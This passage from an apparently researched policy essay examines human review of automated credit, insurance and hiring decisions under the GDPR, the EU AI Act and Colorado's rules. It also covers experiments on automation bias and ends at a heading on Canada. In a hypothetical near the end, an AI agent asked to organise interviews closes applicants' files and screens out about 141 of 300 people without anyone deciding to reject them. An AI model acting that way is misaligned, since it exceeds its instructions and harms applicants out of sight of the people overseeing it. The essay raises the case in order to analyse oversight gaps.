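More recent research on lending also finds benefits from disagreement. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study, by contrast, overrode the test on their own initiative and did worse, so the quality of reviewers' reasons for disagreeing may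 matter more than how often they disagree.

### Larger errors and fewer corrections

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, reports an experiment in which reviewers were less likely to correct large errors than small ones. Review would still be valuable if it missed only small errors. In the experiment, 292 students at ETH Zurich estimated from short profiles how well other people had done in a maths test, and could use an estimate from a statistical model or from a person. The two sources were equally accurate.

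When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66 per cent chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with larger errors, and tended to adjust them by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the students failed as a safeguard against the model's large errors.

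The students also adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones, even though the two were almost identical. That similarity makes this a cleaner test of automation bias than most. In the University of Washington experiment, by contrast, people may have followed the AI only because they had no better way to choose.

The students had only a short profile and no way to check anything, so they had little chance of recognising a large error. An underwriter, however, can phone the credit agency about a merged file. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewers who are given the same few facts as the software, but weaker evidence about those who can investigate.

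### What seems to make review better

Regulators often recommend giving reviewers more time, better explanations, training and independence. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

Some of the best evidence is on **incentives**, though it mostly shows the harm that bad ones do. In the car loan experiment, the gap between people and software was widest around the lending thresholds where underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Competition for customers also changed how trade creditors used their discretion. Both experiments were randomised, but neither randomised incentives, so other differences between these loans may have contributed to the results. The European professionals could have earned more by following the AI but did not, so paying reviewers for good results is not enough.

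Encouraging reviewers to question the software worked in Lu's field experiment with loan officers. The evidence for training about bias is weaker. Before they chose candidates, some participants in a study by Wilson and colleagues took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a racial group with an idea such as high status. They chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job up to 13 per cent more often, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant. Participants' hiring experience did not appear to matter.

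Experience can become a disadvantage when the software is good. Kaya and Bogers cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 research on AI-assisted recruiting, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If reviewers put in less effort as the software improves, *d* falls along with *e*, and even a small share of spoiled decisions makes review harmful.

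There is little evidence on how the time reviewers spend on a case affects their decisions. At Jobindex, gender parity was better among the candidates recruiters contacted than among those they only viewed. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer scrutiny, and suggest that heavy workloads explain some of the variation between months. But they did not measure or vary the time recruiters spent on each candidate. Wilson and colleagues did not vary time either, and gave everyone four minutes. The average of 1.2 seconds at Cigna is clearly too short to read a claim, but a bank can't learn from these studies whether 20 minutes is better than ten.

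The evidence that explanations help reviewers is mixed. The European professionals could see that the generic system counted gender, yet they were as likely to follow it as the fair one. Everyone who received AI advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without one. Wilson and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations help more when a task is difficult, and that their effect depends on the type of explanation.

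The Dutch data protection authority and Colorado's attorney general both value a first judgement made before the reviewer sees the output. This seems sensible, but none of these experiments properly tests whether it makes the final decision more accurate. Wilson and colleagues' participants made their first choices without AI, but those choices were about different candidates, and the participants still followed the AI's recommendations afterwards. At Jobindex, recruiters saw the software's list first and achieved their best gender parity in the searches they made afterwards.

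### Green's objection to oversight rules

A law requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often fail to correct the software. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such laws can make it easier to use bad systems. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight in government that he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.

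Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the promise of a human check reassures officials and the public. An agency can therefore adopt an algorithm with known faults that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

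Recent evidence supports at least the concern about misplaced confidence. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who work with high-risk AI and reported that many providers rely on human oversight to reduce risks (FRA, 2025). It warned that this is "not a blanket solution", because the people overseeing a system may over-rely on it or miss its mistakes. Cigna's signed refusals show how a formal review can make an automated process look respectable.

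The second step is harder to prove than the first, because testing it would require comparing how readily organisations adopt faulty systems with and without an oversight rule. It is uncertain how much the rule encourages adoption. Some agencies would probably have bought the same software anyway, and in those cases even a weak review might be better than none.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than leaving decisions to algorithms. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval.

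A regulator could apply the evidence requirement to private firms, though a public vote on every bank's credit model would be impractical. Before a bank relied on underwriters as a safeguard, it would have to test them on cases with known outcomes and show that they corrected more errors than they introduced. If they failed, the bank would have to improve the review or the model, or stop using the model for that decision.

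### Private information and fair procedure

One reply to Green is that reviewers help when they know something the model does not. The best support for this is the trade credit experiment, in which discretion improved credit risk only where public information was scarcest. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, examines such information at a Chinese small-business lender, where loan officers make the final decision after an AI model has processed the application. The officers' written comments cover matters such as business prospects, family support, referrals and explanations of lawsuits or cash flow, according to a discussant's slides, *Discussion*.

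This reply does not justify reviews in which the underwriter sees only the score and the data behind it. A trigger could also require the reviewer to obtain new information, such as a payslip or the applicant's own account, before confirming an adverse decision. Each review would take longer, but the reviewer would at least have a chance of making a better decision than the software.

Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only purpose of review. Green himself acknowledges the argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical questions or a person's particular circumstances. He also cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. On this view, a dismissed warehouse worker is entitled to have a person listen to her, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

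Kaya and Bogers cite one study in which participants perceived AI as fairer than people in hiring, and another in which applicants saw AI screening of résumés as less fair. Either way, a right to be heard, like a right to a trial, does not depend on a majority wanting to use it.

The argument from fair procedure supports a review only if the applicant has a say in it. If an underwriter checks refusals without hearing from applicants and also adds errors, neither accuracy nor procedure justifies the review. A hearing can also make decisions less accurate. If sympathetic reviewers approve loans that borrowers can't repay, some of those borrowers will end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

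A bank could reduce this problem by letting every refused applicant speak to an underwriter, but requiring the underwriter to record a specific fact that the model lacked or misread before reversing the decision. The applicant with the merged file would get her loan, because the underwriter could point to the stranger's debts, but a good impression alone would not justify a reversal. The rule would also block some good decisions based on experience that an underwriter can't put into words, so the bank would need to compare the loans made under it with those made under freer discretion.

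## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require a person to review each credit, insurance or employment decision. A fixed rule determines which AI systems need human oversight, but how much they need depends on a standard. The Act leaves a bank and its software supplier to make most of the decisions about who reviews which files and what the reviewers need to know. Those decisions affect whether review corrects more errors than it adds.

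### How a system becomes high-risk

Most of the duties in the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its supplier intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness and, in life and health insurance, assessing risk and setting prices. In employment, it covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and allocating tasks based on a worker's behaviour or traits.

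| Software | Position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Scores loan applicants | High-risk |
| Detects financial fraud | Excluded from the credit entry |
| Prices an individual's health insurance | High-risk |
| Prices car insurance | Not listed |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Copies details from CVs into a form | Listed as recruitment, but probably exempt |
| Recommends dismissals from performance data | High-risk |

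The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing. Software that a private health insurer uses only to refuse claims would therefore probably not be high-risk under Annex III, although the American cases show how much harm such refusals can do.

The exemption in the table comes from Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

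- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or spotting duplicates.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

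A listed system that profiles people does not qualify for this exemption, whichever condition it meets. Scoring a borrower or ranking a job applicant is profiling, so the exemption does not cover most of the software that borrowers and job applicants worry about.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), describes a hiring system in which software extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, converts them into numbers, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. The system is high-risk because it scores applicants, even though a person makes the final choice. A separate tool that only extracted the facts might be exempt.

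Colorado's law also depends on whether software materially influences a decision, and the state needed a presumption to make that test workable. The EU's rule on profiling mostly avoids this problem because nobody has to find out how heavily a recruiter relied on the software's scores.

The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. This resembles New York's self-assessment but leaves more evidence, because the provider must document its reasoning, show it to a national authority on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to include a summary of their grounds for claiming the exemption, so outsiders can see that a provider has claimed it but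 not why.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification also depends on the purpose the provider specifies. Contracts and advertising count as evidence of that purpose. *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) warns that careless wording in either could accidentally make a system high-risk. For example, a company that advertises its program as a way to find the best candidates will struggle to claim that the program only files CVs.

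High-risk classification is the Act's fixed trigger for the duty of human oversight, which applies even if a particular use of the system is harmless. But the duty attaches to the system rather than to each decision, so classification alone does not require a person to review any individual case.

### What Article 14 asks of the provider

The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly a rule about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build the necessary measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

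Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. A bank might need closer oversight of software that refuses mortgage applications on its own than of software that advises an underwriter on small overdrafts. The article does not specify how many cases a person must check or a minimum time for reviewing each one.

The Act requires high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

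In the Dutch regulator's example, a manager could not correct a mistaken alert. The power to reverse an output would have helped him. Article 14 makes the supplier responsible for giving him that power, but it does not require him to look at every alert.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 4,000 applicants a year, and its overseers examine a random sample of 200. If the credit agency has wrongly merged 40 of the 4,000 files, the sample has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An alert overseer who saw one could find the fault and have it corrected. With only four merged files, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. In both cases, most of the people affected are outside the sample, and their refusals stand unless the bank goes back to look for them.

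Baum and Laux call this kind of oversight asynchronous, because the overseer acts after the decision and mainly improves later ones. In synchronous oversight, a person can step in before a decision takes effect. Overseers can also set limits in advance, for example by blocking automatic refusals of anyone whose records conflict. A bank could combine all three, and under Article 14 the mix depends on the risks.

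Under Article 14, the system must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, meaning that they may rely on the system too much, especially when it advises people who make the decisions. Awareness may not change much, since a warning made little difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience.

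The EDPS proposes a stronger response, in which a deployer whose operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is deciding alone and supervise it accordingly. A bank would then have to show that its underwriters use their own judgment, but Article 14 contains no such presumption.

### What deployers have to do

Article 26 requires deployers, such as banks and employers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources, so a bank could meet this duty with one well-trained team for all its branches or with an underwriter for every file.

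Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists other duties for deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. They must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

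This last duty closes a gap in data protection law that Levitina (2024) identifies in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. A firm that claims to have a human reviewer may conclude that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and then tell people nothing about its software. Those people cannot easily discover that the reviewer does very little. Under the AI Act, a firm must give the notice for a high-risk system even if a person makes the final decision.

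Lenders, and insurers that price life or health cover, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system for these purposes. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* discusses this duty. The assessment must describe how the firm will carry out human oversight. An ordinary private employer does not have to make one, so a retailer can introduce hiring software without writing down what its managers should check.

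The Act is also meant to spare banks and insurers duplicate work. A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law is deemed to meet the Act's duty to monitor the system. But those rules mainly protect the institution's soundness. A bank can be sound while refusing good borrowers, so a supervisor would have to look for mistaken refusals separately.

Deployers can oversee a system only as well as they understand it, and understanding has become harder with language models. Working with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Punzi and colleagues examined recruitment software that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs and score candidates. The firm that builds the hiring product is responsible for its compliance, but may not get enough technical information from the model's developer. The employer then lacks that information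 too, so its recruiter may have the authority to reject a score but no good way to tell when to do so.

### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* gives a person the right to have a deployer explain the role an AI system played in a decision based on its output, and the main elements of that decision. The right covers systems in most of the Annex III categories, including credit, insurance and employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

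The right to an explanation does not require the decision to be solely automated. An applicant can use it when an underwriter refused her loan after reading a score. However, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a borrower may get her explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

Article 86 does not require the bank to reconsider its decision. Even if the explanation revealed the stranger's debts, the applicant would still need the directive, Article 22 of the GDPR or a national law to make the bank do so.

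### Two people to confirm a face match

The Act contains one fixed trigger for human review, in Article 14(5). It applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from features such as their faces, without their active participation. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

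An employer might compare security footage from a warehouse with staff photographs to find out who took a parcel. If the software identifies a packer, two people must confirm the match before the employer disciplines her on that basis. The two-person rule does not cover a door scanner that only checks whether she is the person on her pass.

If two checkers each wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches and judge independently, both will confirm only 4 per cent. But if each also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true matches, requiring both to agree loses almost 10 per cent of them. That loss is probably acceptable when the next step is an accusation of theft. The benefit shrinks if the second checker copies the first, so the word "separately" is important.

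The recitals suggest that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a log can prove that two people clicked, but Cigna's records show that a click may involve little actual review.

EU and national legislators can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from this requirement, the Act's strictest rule on review, if they consider it disproportionate. These areas include some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest.

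The Act does not explain why two people must verify a face match when a mortgage refusal may need no human review. One plausible reason is that a face match has a right answer, which people can check by comparing images, whereas underwriters who disagree about a borrower cannot settle the matter that way.

### The Act beside Article 22

Baum and Laux argue that lawyers often confuse the GDPR and the EU AI Act. Many read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring someone to approve each decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can intervene. A firm can have one of these people without the other.

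Suppose that in 2028 a bank uses a credit model that meets all the Act's design requirements. Trained staff monitor its errors, examine a sample of refusals each week and can reverse any of them. The model refuses the applicant with the merged file, and her refusal is not in the sample. The bank relies on the GDPR's contract exception, but when she asks for a person to look at her case, it declines because the weekly checks have found no problem. The bank may well have complied with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, but it has breached Article 22(3) of the GDPR.

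At a second bank, an underwriter reads every file carefully and reaches her own decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Even if all her decisions are right, the bank breaches Article 26 of the AI Act because it has never trained her to use its credit model, ignores the supplier's instructions and deletes the logs after a week.

The second underwriter decides on loans and is also the only person overseeing the model. Baum and Laux warn that firms need to plan for this overlap. An underwriter who has come to assess borrowers the way the model does is less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

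Article 22 of the GDPR covers some automated decisions that the AI Act does not. Many of the German banks' traffic-light systems, for example, apply if-then rules that managers wrote, and such software may not count as AI under the Act. The GDPR still protects customers who are refused after a red light.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed. The new date applies to the classification rules and the duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27.

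Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that make a credit or hiring system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank that received a request before then would have a strong argument under the Act for refusing it.

Many systems will remain outside the Act even after that date. If a system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its private-sector operators only once its design changes significantly. The amendment's recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring program in 2029 and have none of these duties, if the supplier first sold it in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities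 must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

This exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave old software unchanged. It is unclear whether retraining a credit model on data from new borrowers counts as a significant change in its design. If it does, some banks may put off retraining that would make their scores more accurate.

### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. It produced drafts in May, including *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which has a section on how human involvement affects classification. In September the Commission's website still described the guidelines as a draft.

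The Act separately requires the Commission to issue guidance on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight in Article 14. The changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now require the guidance to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well.

European technical standards are voluntary, but Smuha explains that a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose) is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A standard on oversight could therefore turn the open wording of Article 14 into something close to a checklist. The 2026 amendment cites delays in preparing the standards as a reason for postponing the law, and asks the Commission to have support ready in time.

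Until then, firms have to rely on less authoritative help. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Punzi and colleagues found that the Act gives "limited operational guidance", so they offer developers of recruitment systems a list of questions based on its requirements. Neither gives a firm the legal protection of a harmonised standard.

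The amendment also relaxed the duty on providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, so the change matters more for other staff.

### Oversight without a pass mark

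The main argument for a flexible standard is that reviewers' performance varies widely. Discretion helped some trade creditors, but human underwriters at the car lender did worse than software. A rule that sent every refusal to a person would treat these firms alike, and might add errors at the car lender. Article 14 lets a firm assign overseers where they help, and use sampling or preset limits where reviewing individual files doesn't help.

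Flexibility also suits the range of systems in Annex III. A retailer that dismisses ten people a year can have a manager spend a day on each case. A lender that scores 10,000 applicants a day can't, but it has enough data to detect faults that no manager would see in ten files.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word. Levitina objects that neither the Act nor the GDPR ensures the quality of the human part of a decision. The Act requires overseers to be competent and trained, but a competent person can still miss most of the mistakes. She argues that firms should set requirements for their reviewers, examine how they perform and keep assessing whether their control works. Otherwise a firm may care more about appearing to comply than about protecting anyone, a risk she calls "compliance washing".

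Article 14 sets no score at which human oversight fails, and Article 26 does not expressly require a bank to test its overseers with known errors. Suppose two banks each run such a test by adding 50 files with known errors to their overseers' work. The overseers find 35 at the first bank and three at the second. The second bank's oversight is plainly worse, but both banks have trained their staff, given them authority and followed the supplier's instructions.

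The second bank would have trouble meeting the EDPS's definition of effective oversight, which requires a tangible benefit to outcomes. But the EDPS states that its paper is not a legal interpretation, and a court could decide that Article 14 requires only a real opportunity to intervene.

A harmonised standard could settle part of this by requiring firms to provide the kind of evidence Green wanted from public agencies, without setting one pass mark for every system. Even a duty to measure would give regulators results to compare, which a list of trained employees does not.

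## Whether fixed triggers fit tools used in changing ways

Article 14 lets a firm adapt its oversight to its system, but the firm first has to know what the system does. A credit model always turns an application into a score. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot can summarise a job application, compare two candidates, rank 300 of them or write the rejection letters, depending on what an employee types.

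The assistant's influence also depends on how the employee uses it. A recruiter with ten applications may read the assistant's summary of each and then the CV, but with 300 applications and one afternoon she may read only the summaries. Her employer may not know this. Barnes & Thornburg warns that recruiters and managers may use public AI tools on their own initiative, which can bring a company under Colorado's law without the company realising it.

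### Four uses of one assistant

Suppose the retailer with 300 applicants gives its recruiter an assistant. She might use it in any of these ways:

- (a) It summarises each CV, and she chooses whom to interview.
- (b) She asks "who fits best?" and it names five people.
- (c) It ranks all 300 applicants.
- (d) It scores all 300 and sends a rejection to everyone below 60.

The table shows which of four tests each use triggers. The named-decision rule is hypothetical. It is modelled on the American rules for medical refusals and requires a person to review every rejection of a job applicant. The last column assumes that the supplier sells the assistant for recruitment.

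| Use | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado's influence test | Named-decision rule | AI Act high-risk class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Summarises CVs | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| (b) Names the best five | Doubtful | Presumed | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Ranks everyone | Doubtful | Presumed | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Rejects below a score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only (d) clearly falls under Article 22. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, though the retailer may still qualify for an exception. Under (b) and (c), whether Article 22 applies can differ between applicants, as it did in the UK recruitment inquiry, and it depends on what the recruiter has read. She could type the same prompt, "who fits best?", in two different situations. If she had already read all 300 CVs, the assistant's answer is only a second opinion, but if she asked first and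 read nothing else, the assistant in effect rejected 295 people.

Use (a) probably stays outside Article 22 as long as she really chooses. That could change if the summaries began with "does not meet the requirements" and she rejected everyone they described that way.

In Colorado, the presumption of influence applies once a recruiter has seen a recommendation, rank or score. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the October draft in which the presumption applies even though the tool sorts applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without scoring them.

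For (d), Crenshaw asked the state to exclude tools that apply "if-then" cut-offs set by people, because such tools exercise no discretion. But the retailer chose only the cut-off, as with a minimum credit score, and the assistant used its judgement to produce the scores.

The named-decision rule produces the same result in every row because it depends on what happens to the applicant. Italy's Article 41 would produce the opposite result in every row, since it treats screening as separate from the final decision to hire. Under either rule, the recruiter cannot change the result by rewording her prompt.

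Under the AI Act, a hiring product that only summarises CVs might fall under the exemption for preparatory work, unless it profiles people. Listing an applicant's jobs and dates is arguably not profiling, but adding a sentence about how reliable the applicant seems probably is.

A general office assistant is harder to classify, because its supplier may never have intended it for recruitment. It could then fall outside the high-risk class even in use (d). Article 25 of the Act partly closes this gap by giving the provider's duties to any firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer that sets up an office assistant to rank CVs for all its shops probably changes its purpose in this way, but it is much less clear that one recruiter does so by typing one prompt. If she does, her employer would need technical information about a model it did not build.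 Punzi and colleagues found that even firms that sell hiring products had difficulty obtaining such information.

The two remaining triggers add little here. An applicant's right to request a review generally depends on the first two columns, so someone the recruiter rejected after reading a poor summary may have no such right. A referral range needs a score, which (a) and (b) do not produce. The recruiter could ask for marks out of 100, but nobody would have checked what a mark of 60 predicts, and the same CV might get 58 on one attempt and 64 on the next.

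### How a summary can steer the choice

Colorado's statute has two exclusions for summaries. A tool does not count as automated decision-making technology if a person uses it "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The statute also excludes actions in which software summarises information without producing a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

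The difference matters if the recruiter uses her assistant for summaries on Monday and a ranking on Tuesday. Monday's summaries remain excluded if "solely" describes each use, but if it describes the tool, her employer may lose the first exclusion for those summaries as well because of Tuesday's ranking. The second exclusion avoids this problem because it applies to one action at a time, but the employer must then make sure that no summary contains an influential inference.

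Even a purely factual summary can affect the choice. Suppose two applicants have each worked in shops for eight years. The assistant writes that the first led a team of 12 and that the second had an 18-month gap in employment, but leaves out that the second trained all the new staff. Every statement is true, but the recruiter invites only the first applicant. The recruiter could discover the omission only by opening the second CV, and the summary was meant to save that work. Omissions are likely because extracting facts from CVs remains difficult when applicants use different layouts and wording, as Punzi and colleagues note.

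If a retailer fills 500 vacancies and interviews 20 people for each, it has 10,000 interview places. If the wording of summaries changes who gets one place in 20, 500 of those places will go to different people. The Joint Research Centre's experiment cannot show how large the effect of a summary would be, because the professionals in it saw grades instead.

The adopted rules may conflict with the statute over tools that organise information. According to Barnes & Thornburg, an output can materially influence a decision if the employer uses it to "filter, organize, or narrow" the information under consideration. But the statute does not cover tools used only to organise information, so an employer could argue that the material-influence test does not apply to them. The argument is weaker if the tool lists the most suitable applicants first, since that is a ranking.

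Colorado seems to restrict the use of AI summaries more once a rejected applicant has asked for a human review. According to Mondaq (2026), the October draft allowed the reviewer to use tools that only summarise or organise information. The adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, provide that AI "may not assist" in this review. If that wording has no exception, an employer may use summaries when rejecting 280 people but not when reconsidering any of them.

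The statute also excludes software that answers people's questions in natural language, such as a general assistant, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for decisions of this kind and its terms of use forbid them. A recruiter who ranks applicants with an assistant intends it for such a decision, so her employer probably can't rely on the exclusion. But the supplier owes the employer documentation only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for such decisions. The employer could therefore have to explain the assistant's role to rejected applicants without help from the company that made it.

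### Agents and split decisions

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each one. Staney reports that on 1 December 2026 OpenAI switched on agents called Dots by default for its enterprise customers, which it described as assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities". He also cites a survey in which 59 per cent of people who used several AI systems said managing them had become a meaningful part of their job. Only 24 per cent said this work appeared in their job description or performance goals.

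Suppose the retailer asks an agent to "get the interviews organised". The agent removes applications that look like duplicates and sets aside files it cannot read. It asks people for missing documents and closes the file of anyone who does not answer within a day. It then checks who can work the required shifts, leaves out those who live far from the shop and offers interviews to the people who reply fastest.

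If each of these six steps removes a tenth of the remaining applicants, about 159 of the 300 are left at the end. No step removes more than 30 people, but together they remove about 141, and nobody at the retailer decides to reject any of them.

Several steps, taken separately, resemble the "routine scheduling" and "administrative routing" that Colorado treats as low-stakes. This exclusion doesn't apply if a process materially influences who is selected. The state could argue that closing a file has that influence, but someone would first have to notice that the agent had closed it.

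The retailer could make the recruiter approve every step for every applicant. At ten seconds each, the approvals, about 1,400 in all, would take her nearly four hours. She might still miss the pattern because she would see only one apparently harmless step at a time.

Starting from the outcome would be more useful. The retailer could compare the list of applicants with the list of those whose applications an employee had read. Anyone who appears only on the first list lost the job without human review, whichever step was responsible. The retailer could also prevent the agent from closing files, so that it had to queue doubtful applications for the recruiter. Both measures require a log that links every action to a named applicant.

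The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA partly supports this approach, since the court treated an earlier step as a decision partly to stop firms from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the process. But that case concerned one score with an obvious effect. A court might find it harder to say which of the agent's six steps was the decision, unless it treated all six as a single decision.

### The case for fixed triggers

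Supporters of fixed triggers argue that firms can predict when the triggers apply. Loans bunched just inside the FHA's 2013 limit, which supports this because it shows how well people understood the limit. But a fixed trigger can still be hard to predict. UK employers misjudged whether their own decisions were solely automated, because the answer depended on how carefully managers read.

A fixed trigger is also easy to audit if an inspector can check it from records. If the law requires review of every rejection, the inspector can compare the number of rejections with the number of reviews. Outsiders had no such figures to compare under New York's self-assessed test.

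A fixed trigger can settle whether a company must conduct a review, which makes that duty hard to argue away, but the quality of the review needs a separate check. Cigna's batch signatures show that a company can accept that a doctor must be involved and still defeat the rule's purpose.

### The case against fixed triggers

The first objection is that fixed triggers produce too many pointless reviews. The FHA's experience partly supports this, since defaults did not rise significantly after the agency stopped requiring review of its riskiest loans. AFSA reports that one of its members expected to spend over $200,000 and four to six months preparing to comply with Colorado's rules for adverse employment decisions. The member makes only 10 to 15 such decisions a year, so the first year would cost at least $13,000 per decision.

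That figure comes from a company opposed to the rules, and much of the cost would not recur. It also covers notices and other duties, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a review. Still, it shows that a trigger can be expensive even when it rarely applies, which matters for a small employer whose recruiter occasionally uses an AI assistant.

Fixed triggers also miss harmful cases. The merged credit file fell far below the referral range, and a misleading summary may trigger none of the tests in the table except the named-decision rule. This is a strong objection to relying on a single trigger, although a looser standard would also miss these cases unless someone looked for them.

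Finally, firms and individuals can change their behaviour to avoid a trigger. Mortgage borrowers did this by reducing their debt ratios slightly. A recruiter using a general assistant can do it with almost no effort, by asking for "a short note on each candidate, most relevant first" instead of a ranking. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe a similar incentive in the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive. It excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave firms a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did.

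These objections are strongest against triggers that depend on what the software does. A trigger that depends on the rejection itself still works after any change of prompt or product, but it would send the recruiter about 280 files for each vacancy. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 23 hours, and she would soon be tempted to hurry. The designs below try to keep some of the certainty of a fixed trigger without that workload.

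### Presumptions and missing prompts

To rebut Colorado's presumption when a recruiter has used a general assistant, an employer needs a record of what the recruiter asked, what the assistant answered and what the recruiter read afterwards. If the recruiter used a private account, the employer may have no such record.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that, under the state's August draft, a company that could not explain how AI had influenced a decision would not meet its duty to inform the applicant. According to Mondaq, the October draft also took into account whether the company instructed staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the software had processed data that a person could not reasonably review. The second factor would count against a recruiter who claimed to have independently checked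 300 CVs in an afternoon.

Nobody has measured whether the presumption leads to better review, since the law has not taken effect. The details could weaken it. According to Byte Back (2026), the standard the state later chose for its October draft made it easier to argue that a tool was outside the law. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the hearing that month still disagreed about how to treat cases in which the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. The presumption also has no effect on use (a) if the summaries fall under one of the exclusions.

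### Canada's impact levels

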